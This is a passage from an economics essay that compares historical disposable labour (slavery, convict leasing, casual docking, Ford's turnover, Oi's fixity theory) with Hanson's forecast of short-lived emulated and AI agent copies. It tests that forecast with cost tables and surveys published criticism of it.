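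Estate accounts were also a poor guide to what people knew. One inventory of a Jamaican owner's properties valued 51 medical attendants at an average of £68, against £98 for all 2,990 people listed, because most of the attendants were old or ill. Yet some white doctors admitted that African treatments for yaws, a disfiguring skin disease, worked better than their own. A sick woman named Bessie asked her owner to let her leave the white doctor for a black one called Ormond. The inventory's prices measured how much fieldwork a person could do, so they were no use for working out what an estate lost when a healer died.

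Resistance by enslaved people added a cost that individual planters left out of their calculations. In the 1730s Jamaica's government spent at least £2,000 a month fighting the Maroons, communities of people who had escaped slavery and their descendants. It raised part of the money through a duty on each enslaved person imported or re-exported, which worked much like the charge per copy considered earlier.

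Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, which stopped the supply of replacements from Africa. If planters had responded only to prices, they would have begun to protect the people they already held. They did encourage births, but they had started doing so in the late eighteenth century under abolitionist pressure. The enslaved population of the British Caribbean still fell by 14%, from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834, according to Higman's *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* (1986). Barbados was the only major sugar colony to avoid the decline. In Demerara-Essequibo, now part of Guyana, the share of enslaved people over 50 rose from 4.3% to 14.1% between 1817 and 1832, and planters could no longer replenish their workforce by buying young men.

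Historians disagree about whether treatment improved. The Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* describes the view that few slaveholders improved conditions much because falling sugar prices were cutting their profits. Planters who expected Parliament to end slavery soon also had less reason to pay for raising children. The effect of higher replacement costs is therefore clearer in how planters treated births than in how hard they worked people. Slavery ended after a large uprising in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32 and an act of Parliament in 1833.

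### Convict leasing

After the American Civil War, Southern states rented prisoners to companies at a monthly rate. A company that worked a prisoner to death lost nothing, because the state supplied another at the same rate. A Southern delegate to a charities conference in 1883 summed up the attitude as "One dies, get another." By contrast, a planter who worked an enslaved person to death lost the purchase price.

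The historian David Oshinsky found that 126 of Mississippi's 735 black state prisoners died in 1882, or 17%, compared with two of 83 white prisoners. Many were serving time for petty theft. An 1876 law made stealing a pig punishable by up to five years in prison, and the number of state prisoners rose from 272 in 1874 to 1,072 in 1877. The state was in effect producing replacement workers, and nobody recorded the families' loss of a parent or son among the costs of producing coal or cotton.

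Convict leasing could end without a change in either condition in the proposition. Leased prisoners in Tennessee's coal mines could not strike or quit as free miners could. In 1891, free miners who were losing work to them marched on the stockades and released the prisoners, and the state let its lease lapse a few years later. Alabama was the last state to end leasing, in 1928.

### Ford's five-dollar day

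Ford is the standard example of an employer that found it expensive to treat workers as replaceable. In 1913 more than 50,000 men left its Detroit car factory, which had an average workforce of 13,623, a turnover of 370%. In January 1914 Ford cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raised minimum pay from about $2.34 a day to $5 for workers who qualified. Turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915.

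Ford did not save enough on training to cover the raise. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, quote a student who worked at the factory as saying that most jobs took five to ten minutes to learn. They put the cost of training and breaking in a replacement at no more than a week's pay, or $30. On that basis, lower turnover saved about 16 cents per worker per day, roughly 6% of what the raise cost. Even the most favourable monthly figures bring this to only 19%. Raff and Summers add that turnover very plausibly had other costs, such as leaving managers unsure how many men would turn up. A recession in the Detroit area may account for up to half of the fall in turnover in 1914.

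Ford gained more from having everyone present and working hard. In 1913 a tenth of the workforce was absent on an average day, so the factory had to find 1,300 or 1,400 stand-ins who didn't know the job. On an assembly line, one slow or missing man delays all the others. By October 1914 absence was down to 2.5%. Between 1913 and 1914 the company produced 15% more cars a day with 14% fewer workers, and its profits rose. Some of that came from new machinery, and some from pressure on the workers. One foreman recalled that since the men were getting twice the wages, managers wanted twice the work and "simply turned up the speed of the lines".

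Raff and Summers (1986) concluded that Ford's five-dollar day supports efficiency-wage theory, which holds that a firm can profit by paying more than it needs to attract workers. Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, rejected the usual versions of that theory for this case and argued that Ford was sharing profits with workers who might otherwise act together. Under either account, individual workers were easy to replace, but Ford raised pay because together they could do great damage to a tightly connected production process.

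The higher pay did not make the work bearable for everyone. One Ford labourer said that if he kept fitting the same nut for much longer, "I will be Nut No. 86 in the Pontiac bughouse", meaning the local asylum. Eleven days after the raise took effect, an assembly worker's wife wrote a letter, now held by The Henry Ford museum, asking Ford to investigate conditions on the line. Half of the five dollars was officially a share of profits. According to *The Five Dollar Day* (SUNY Press), workers received that half only if their efficiency and home life met the company's standards, and inspectors visited their houses to check.

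Few employers followed Ford at first. *History of Labor Turnover in the U.S* shows that annual turnover often exceeded 100% in American industry in the early twentieth century and fell substantially only in the 1920s. More recent evidence suggests that turnover harms a production line beyond the cost of training new workers. A Wharton study of smartphone production in China, reported by Quality Digest, found that a stable workforce was valuable even though much of the labour was unskilled.

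### Whom firms keep in a slump

The economist Walter Oi explained why firms dismiss some workers quickly and keep others through bad times. As Uneasy Money's *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016) quotes him, labour is "a quasi-fixed factor". Most of its cost is wages, which stop when the worker leaves, but some is money the firm has already spent on hiring and training. In the version given by Oi (1983), in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, a firm decides as follows:

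hire a worker if value of work ≥ w + q

keep a worker if value of work ≥ w

Here w is the hourly wage and q is the cost of hiring and training, spread over the hours the firm expects the worker to stay. The firm can't recover that money by dismissing the worker, so q doesn't affect the second decision.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $20 an hour and costs almost nothing to recruit. An engineer earns $40 an hour, and the firm spent $20,000 on recruitment and training that it expects to recover over 2,000 hours, so q is $10 an hour. Before a recession, the warehouse worker's work is worth $20 an hour and the engineer's is worth $50. If the recession cuts both values by 15%, the warehouse worker's work is worth $17, which is less than the wage, so the firm lets the worker go. It keeps the engineer, whose work is worth $42.50, still more than the $40 wage. The firm might even keep an engineer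 whose work was temporarily worth less than $40, to avoid spending another $20,000 when demand recovered.

Oi called the ratio q/(w + q) the degree of fixity. It is 20% for the engineer and close to zero for the warehouse hand or the Victorian docker. He concluded that skills specific to one firm matter only in firms with a thousand or more employees, but matter enough there to make long employment common. He cited an estimate that by the age of thirty, 40% of employed Americans were in a job that would last twenty years or more.

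A one-day copy would have an even lower degree of fixity than most casual workers. If it costs 10 cents to start and brief, works for twelve hours and uses $1 of hardware an hour, its degree of fixity is 0.8%. An employer would stop creating such copies as soon as demand fell. Training the template is also a sunk cost, but ending a copy doesn't put that investment at risk.

Even an experienced lasting worker would get less protection than the engineer. Firms keep idle engineers on the payroll because someone else may hire them before business picks up. A digital worker can be stored on disk for 6 cents an hour, at the price in the earlier storage example, and can't take another job in the meantime if the firm controls the file. Oi's theory therefore predicts that in a slump employers would keep their templates and most experienced copies but stop running them.

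### Agency and platform work today

Temporary agencies sell labour with a low degree of fixity, because the client firm pays for the hours it needs and the agency does the recruiting. American agencies employed about 2.5 million temporary workers in 2025, down from about 3.2 million at the 2022 peak, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Total employment grew over the same period. When clients became cautious, they sent agency workers home first, as Oi's theory predicts. Temporary workers made up less than 2% of American employees in 2025, which suggests that most employers want something from their workers that temporary hiring can't provide.

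Platforms for driving and delivery go further, because they don't promise even a day's work. Uber alone had more than eight million drivers and couriers worldwide in 2025. A platform pays nothing for the time a driver spends waiting, so it gains from a large reserve of labour, as the wharves did. It keeps a rating for each driver, but in most cities losing one driver has little effect on its business. A driver who loses the account can lose their livelihood, and may still be making payments on a car.

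Governments are again trying to make employers bear more of these costs. A European Union directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules that make it easier for platform workers to claim employee status and that require a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 will require employers to offer guaranteed hours to many people on zero-hours contracts and to pay for shifts they cancel at short notice. Both laws came about because workers could vote, join unions and describe their working lives in public, rather than because workers were scarce.

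### What would carry over to copies

Human replacements were usually cheap only because someone else had paid for them. African families had raised the adults whom planters bought, the poor rates fed dockers between ships, and Southern courts supplied the mines with prisoners. Replacing a copy is cheap without any such subsidy, because the cost of training one template is spread across all its copies. The financial case for discarding workers is therefore stronger for copies than for people. The public also has less reason to object to the expense, since ratepayers had to help support underemployed dockers and their children, whereas a paused copy needs no food and has no children to support.

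Replacements would also be more reliable than Ford's, who didn't know the job, because every copy of a template starts the day with the same training and habits. This would remove most of the disruption that made turnover expensive in Detroit. But any refusal would also be much larger. If one copy walks out because of something in the template's memories, the other 999 probably have the same reason and can act on it without coordinating. The employer's obvious response would be to go back to an earlier template, an option employers didn't have with the dockers in 1889.

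Dockers turned away at the gate came back the next day and remembered how they had been treated. They could compare grievances, collect money and plan, which made unions possible. Ending a copy is more final than dismissing a worker, because it leaves nobody to organise. A copy with an hour to live would gain nothing from a strike that succeeded next month. It might strike for the sake of later copies if it cared about its lineage, as Shulman's devoted workers do, but an employer would prefer to copy workers who were devoted to the job.

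All the copies in a lineage could bargain more effectively together than a single copy could alone. If they did all the legal work in a city, they could refuse to work until employers agreed to keep them running, like a union that every worker had joined. But while the dock companies in 1889 could not quickly find enough strikebreakers, an employer of digital workers would need to find only one, which it could then copy.

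Scarcity helped dockers after the war because employers had to treat scarce workers better to keep them. In a market for copies, the scarce input would be chips or energy, and a shortage of either would hurt the copies by making a resting worker more expensive to keep. People have also protected themselves from mistreatment by quitting and voting, but whether copies could do so would depend on whether the law gave them any standing.

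Pressure from outsiders is the force most likely to carry over to digital workers. Tennessee's miners acted because prisoners were taking their work, and human bookkeepers might oppose copies that cost $1 an hour for the same reason. Others might object on the copies' behalf, as British abolitionists did for enslaved people they had never met. Such campaigns can change the law without the workers' help. But they took decades to succeed, and employers can avoid labour laws by moving the work. Shipping companies could send their cargo through Felixstowe, and an employer could move digital workers to another country in the time it takes to transfer a file.

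## How the forecast changes with copying cost and mind design

A digital worker is a very large file, and moving it can take longer than the job it is needed for. Hanson treats copying as nearly free and assumes that minds get tired, can't be split into parts and can't share memories. Changing any one of these assumptions can make it cheaper to keep a worker than to create and discard copies, or make the choice between them unimportant.

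### One comparison

The earlier formulas combine into a single test. A fresh copy is cheaper per unit of output than a lasting worker when

1 + k/(ch) < (1 + r)/(1 + g)

The left side is the fresh copy's cost and the right side is the lasting worker's, both as multiples of the hardware cost c. As before, k is the cost of starting a copy, h is the number of hours the copy works, r is the lasting worker's hours of rest per hour of work, and g is the extra output that worker produces because of its memories.

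In the first row of the table, hardware costs $1 an hour. A copy costs 10 cents to start and works for one hour. The lasting worker rests one hour for each hour it works, and its memories make it 10% more productive. Each later row changes one or two of these values.

| Change from the first case | Fresh copy, cost per unit | Lasting worker, cost per unit | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.10 | $1.82 | Fresh copy |
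| Starting a copy costs $1 | $2.00 | $1.82 | Lasting worker (reversed) |
| Hardware costs 10 cents an hour | $0.20 | $0.18 | Lasting worker (reversed) |
| Memories add 100% to output | $1.10 | $1.00 | Lasting worker (reversed) |
| Half an hour of rest per hour of work | $1.10 | $1.36 | Fresh copy |
| No rest at all | $1.10 | $0.91 | Lasting worker (reversed) |
| Half an hour of rest, and memories add 40% | $1.10 | $1.07 | Lasting worker (reversed) |
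| Starting a copy costs $1, but it works 12 hours | $1.08 | $1.82 | Fresh copy |

In the first case, the answer reverses if a copy costs more than 82 cents to start, its task takes less than about seven minutes, or memories add more than 82% to output. It also reverses if the lasting worker can work almost 20 hours a day. These margins are wide, but each assumes nothing else changes. The seventh row combines two changes that reverse the answer together, though neither would alone.

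The test also assumes that firms compete on cost per unit. When profit margins are wide, a gain much smaller than 82% can justify keeping a worker.

### If minds do not tire

If workers don't need rest, discarding copies no longer brings the main saving described in *The Age of Em*. Even if new copies cost nothing to start, any worker whose memories help at all is then worth keeping, unless continuing it costs more for some other reason. Language-model agents do cost more to continue, because they reread their history. In the earlier example with Claude Fable 5.2, rereading raised the cost of each call by half, which has the same effect as half an hour of rest per hour of work. The fresh copy is therefore cheaper again, at $1.10 against $1.36 for the continued one.

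Emulations might also need less rest than people. In his review on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander expects employers to give ems the equivalent of stimulant drugs, applied only to the parts of the brain where they help. Ems have no bodies for the drugs to harm, and an operator can reload a damaged mind from a backup. If such a drug let lasting workers work 20 hours a day, their cost per unit would fall to $1.09, just below that of a one-hour copy, though a twelve-hour copy would still be cheaper at $1.01.

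A drug with delayed side effects would help short-lived copies more than lasting workers. Suppose it raises output by 20% for a day and then leaves the worker useless for a week. A lasting worker couldn't take it regularly, but every copy that ends by evening could, which would cut the one-hour copy's cost per unit from $1.10 to 92 cents. So editing minds to work harder doesn't always favour keeping them.

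### If copying is slow

Hardware costs as much while a mind is loading as while it is running. Suppose an em's state takes up 100 terabytes and the connection moves one terabyte a second, so loading takes 100 seconds. For an em that runs at human speed, the hardware costs less than 3 cents during that wait. At a thousand times human speed, Hanson's typical case, the hardware costs $1,000 per hour of clock time. The same wait then costs $28, while a task that would take an hour at human speed takes 3.6 seconds and costs $1.

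The operator of such a fast em would have to load it in less than three seconds to keep the startup cost below 82 cents. This may be possible, because a fast em runs on many more processors, each of which could load its own part of the mind. A commenter on Slate Star Codex made a similar point about sending ems between cities, noting that a transfer that takes 1,000 hours over one optical fibre takes six minutes over 10,000 fibres. Another commenter guessed that an em might take up a couple of exabytes. Two exabytes would take 23 days to transfer at one terabyte a second.

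An operator who runs the same template repeatedly on the same machine can avoid most of the loading. If only 0.1% of the synapses change during an hour's work, resetting them requires rewriting about 0.1 TB, which takes a tenth of a second and costs 3 cents even at the higher speed. Short-lived copies are therefore cheapest in large trades with a steady flow of similar jobs. If each job needs a different specialist, the operator has to load a whole mind each time, and short tasks are more likely to go to a lasting worker who is already running.

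If prices change as Hanson expects, short tasks would gradually become less suitable for copies. According to the abstract of *Variations*, a late chapter of his book, computing gets steadily cheaper during the em era, while communication gets more expensive relative to computing and memory. If hardware falls from $1 to 10 cents an hour while starting a copy still costs 10 cents, a one-hour copy becomes more expensive than a lasting worker, as in the third row of the table. A twelve-hour copy would still cost only 11 cents per unit. Like a charge per copy, rising startup costs would lengthen copies' lives to a working day before making lasting workers cheaper.

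The forecast also depends on which technology arrives last. Hanson thinks it could be computers, brain scans or cell models. If computers come last, the first ems will run on expensive hardware, so even a long briefing is worthwhile if it avoids paying for rest. If cell models come last, hardware may already be so cheap that a briefing costs more than letting an em rest.

### If copies can merge

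If the plumber's thousand copies could combine their memories every night, the next day's template would remember even a boiler fault that only one copy saw. The copies would still stop running each evening, but calling them disposable would be misleading.

Merging would also reverse the usual advantage of experience, because a lasting worker who remembered only its own jobs would know less than a fresh copy of the merged template. The startup cost would include the cost of merging. If hardware cost $1 an hour, an operator could spend almost $12 on merging for each twelve-hour copy before lasting workers with the same knowledge became cheaper.

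However, a merged mind might wear out quickly if Hanson is right that experience makes minds inflexible. If absorbing another copy's memories ages a mind as much as living through them, merging a thousand copies' working days every night would add 2.7 years of experience a day. The template would gain 200 years in 73 days, so the lineage would have to keep returning to younger backups or merge only the copies that had learned something new.

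Hanson also describes a weaker form of sharing. Two ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching areas of their brains into matching states. A copy about to end could use this to show its successor how a strange noise sounded, which it couldn't convey in written notes. The successor would remember being shown the noise but wouldn't gain the rest of the copy's memories.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson wrote that the upload era would be over once copies could be merged or minds could split off "partials". Many of the consequences he described might then no longer apply. His forecast of short-lived copies was therefore not meant for every kind of digital mind.

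### If minds can be edited or split

A firm that needs someone to match invoices to orders doesn't need most of what a human brain does. If it could run only the tenth of an emulation that reads and compares numbers, it would pay about 10 cents an hour instead of $1. It would have no reason to hire a whole mind for the job, whether for an hour or for life. Ordinary software might do the job for even less. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that cash machines don't maintain social relationships as bank clerks did.

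Hanson doubts that splitting minds will be easy. In one post, he describes the brain as highly integrated, whereas programmers build software from separate modules. This makes software smaller and quicker to write, but it also becomes outdated sooner. In his chapter summaries, he predicts that engineers will weaken some inclinations, such as those towards art, sex or parenting, and enlarge or shrink some brain regions. He thinks ems are unlikely to lose any major human ability completely.

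But the scale that makes templates cheap would also give firms a strong reason to try. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Alexander imagined researchers finding a version of an em that does the same work with 10% less processing, and licensing it for 5% of its wages. If a million copies work twelve hours a day at $1 an hour, a 10% saving is worth $1.2 million a day. Engineers could also test changes much faster on ems than on people. Hanson noted in 1994 that they could rerun an experiment on a mind from exactly the same starting point, though he didn't advocate this and suspected that ordinary human values varied enough to make it unnecessary.

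Editing could also remove the need to search for the one bookkeeper in a thousand who accepts being ended. In Alexander's worst case, an employer controls the reward centres of its workers' brains so that they never want to think about anything except the task. Even that employer would save nothing by ending a worker who never tired and whose memories were useful.

### Criticism of the method

Alexander found it strange that Hanson predicted the future in such detail, including two pages on how ems will swear. Hanson had cited several successful forecasts to support his approach, but Alexander replied that nearly all of them looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and gave simple numbers, such as the size of a population. The only one comparable in scope was John Watkins's list of 28 predictions from 1900. Alexander judged eight of them at least somewhat correct (29%), which is close to the 30%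 that Hanson gave his own book if its assumptions held.

Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true as a whole. Marcus makes a similar complaint in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* about a more recent and equally detailed story of rapid AI progress, which he thinks relies on narrative techniques where it should rely on forecasting.

The forecast about short-lived copies becomes less likely with each condition it depends on. Suppose it needs six things to be true: minds tire, copying is cheap, minds can't merge, wages stay near hardware cost, enough minds are willing and no law intervenes. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, all six would hold only 26% of the time. But they aren't independent, because Hanson's assumption that engineers can copy brains without understanding them implies both that minds tire and that they can't merge. Counting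 those two as one condition raises the figure to 33%. The 80% is only for illustration, but the result depends almost as much on which conditions are counted separately as on the probabilities.

Hanson defends his forecast by saying he wanted a simple "baseline" scenario from which others could work out variations. In the book's *Introduction*, he calls his conclusions "educated and often weak guesses" and expects the real future to be even stranger. He also tells readers to skip around, because sections rarely depend much on earlier ones. If so, the book's conclusions rest on a few shared assumptions more than on each other, and he could be wrong about swearing but still right about working hours. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview in the Los Angeles Review of Books, he describes his method as dividing the future into scenarios defined by different assumptions and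 predicting what follows from each.

This is a good answer to much of the criticism. For example, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, Caplan says Hanson's "single craziest claim" is that the economy will double every month or faster, because zoning rules, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow growth. But the cost comparison doesn't include a growth rate, so short-lived copies could be cheaper even in an economy that grew by 3% a year.

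In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan checked five random pages and also agreed with one relevant claim, that firms able to copy whole productive teams would quickly displace less productive firms. His main objection is that ems would be docile, but docile ems would still need sleep, so firms would still save money by ending them instead of letting them rest.

The defence doesn't help if an assumption shared by several conclusions is wrong. For example, the conclusions about rest, memory and whole minds all fail if engineers learn how brains work before they can copy them.

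Some readers of Hanson's drafts doubted that anyone could predict the behaviour of creatures smarter than themselves. Hanson disagrees, according to the abstract of *Finale*, the book's last chapter. A smarter worker doesn't change the calculations about hardware and rest, but a smarter employer might find a cheaper arrangement than the two in the table.

### Emulation against other routes to AI

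Hanson's main evidence that ems would arrive before human-level AI was an informal survey. According to Alexander, Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come toward human-level ability in twenty years, and they said 5% to 10% of the way. At a steady pace that implies 200 to 400 years in total, and Hanson took the higher figure as a minimum. Alexander objected that surveys of hundreds of researchers had produced estimates of less than 50 years, and that Hanson hadn't asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning would be ready. He added that engineers usually develop their own designs before they can copy biology, as the Wright brothers did with an aeroplane that didn't flap its wings.

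The writer Calum Chace called Hanson's view of AI dogmatic. Hanson replied in *Chace on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that expecting one event to come first is no more dogmatic than expecting the other to. His reply was fair at the time, but language-model agents are already at work, so Alexander has turned out to be right about the order.

Brain emulation has only got as far as insects. In 2024, researchers published a map of all the connections between the 139,255 neurons in an adult female fruit fly's brain, and in September 2026 others completed one of the male's central nervous system (Google Research, *A connectomics milestone*). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the female fly's. The Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) notes that complete maps exist for only a few species and show how a nervous system is organised, not how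 it works.

The same report describes an attempt to fill that gap. Researchers connected a map of the fly's nerve cord to a digital body with 96 leg muscles and used machine learning to predict how the neurons behave. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, a group of neurons produced patterns like those in a living fly. After the male map came out, people made much bigger claims, posting videos of virtual flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026) responds in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. The Beat Saber fly had learned one track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

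Convincing behavior can also come from the wrong brain. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and three colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the wiring of a worm controlled the body of a fly. The researchers trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the result walked very realistically, although no such animal exists. An employer testing a supposed emulation of a lawyer could be fooled in the same way. Good contracts might satisfy the employer, but it would have bought a trained AI and couldn't assume that this lawyer tired or learned as a person does.

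Hanson has argued that ems would matter even in a world full of other AI. In the Overcoming Bias post, he observes that old technologies with many uses often survive beside new ones. People still walk despite having cars, and builders still use wood despite having steel. Human brains are stuck with slow biological hardware, but ems would run on the same computers as other AI. Because mental work is so varied, he expects ems to stay competitive at many jobs for a long time, and even to regain some that people had lost to machines. He thinks his scenario would remain relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income.

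He raised his estimate that the book would be a useful guide from 5% to 80% because of this argument. (Slate Star Codex had quoted the lower figure as 10%.) But the two numbers measure different things. The claim he offers to bet on applies only once ems are as cheap as the median human worker, so the bet doesn't cover whether they ever will be. He also doesn't specify what share of income ems must earn or how long they have to reach it.

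The argument assumes that no single team will suddenly invent a general AI that does almost all mental work better than everything else. Hanson calls that scenario "pretty crazy". So far no team has such a lead, since several companies sell models of similar ability. But the same model can write software, search company accounts and answer customers, which makes it much more general than the specific tools that Hanson described accumulating slowly. In 1994 he also listed human-level AI at competitive hardware costs among the developments that would end the upload era.

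If ems do arrive, cheap agents will probably already be doing the short, routine jobs best suited to short-lived copies, such as matching invoices, where a worker's memories matter least. Ems might be left with work that depends on trust and long acquaintance, where it is more often worth keeping the same worker. Ems could then matter as much as Hanson hopes, but fewer of them would be short-lived. This fits Caplan's view, as summarised on Econlib, that robot-like ems would differ only modestly from other AI, which would leave both competing for the same jobs.

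### A checklist for such forecasts

A reader can ask whether the forecaster assumed or measured each value, and how much it would have to change to alter the answer. The thresholds in the last column are based on the first case in the earlier table, so they apply to workers who need rest.

| What to check | Emulations | Language-model agents | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest per hour of work (r) | Assumed from a twelve-hour day | None | Less than 13 minutes |
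| Startup cost (k) | Assumed to be small | Known from price lists | More than 82 cents |
| Length of task (h) | Inferred from human fatigue | Measured in test runs | Less than about 7 minutes |
| Retained experience (g) | No estimate | Measured, and varies by task | More than 82% |
| Hardware cost (c) | Unknown, with a very wide range | Known from price lists | Less than 12 cents an hour, if startup still costs 10 cents |
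| Merging memories | Assumed impossible | Partly possible through shared notes | Nothing is reversed, but ending a copy loses much less |
| Editing or splitting minds | Assumed to be very limited | Possible through retraining or smaller models | A narrow tool that costs less than either worker |

Some values in the forecast may also change together. Engineers who understood brains well enough to remove the need for sleep could probably shrink or merge minds too, so a forecast that changes only the rest ratio would leave out most of the effect.
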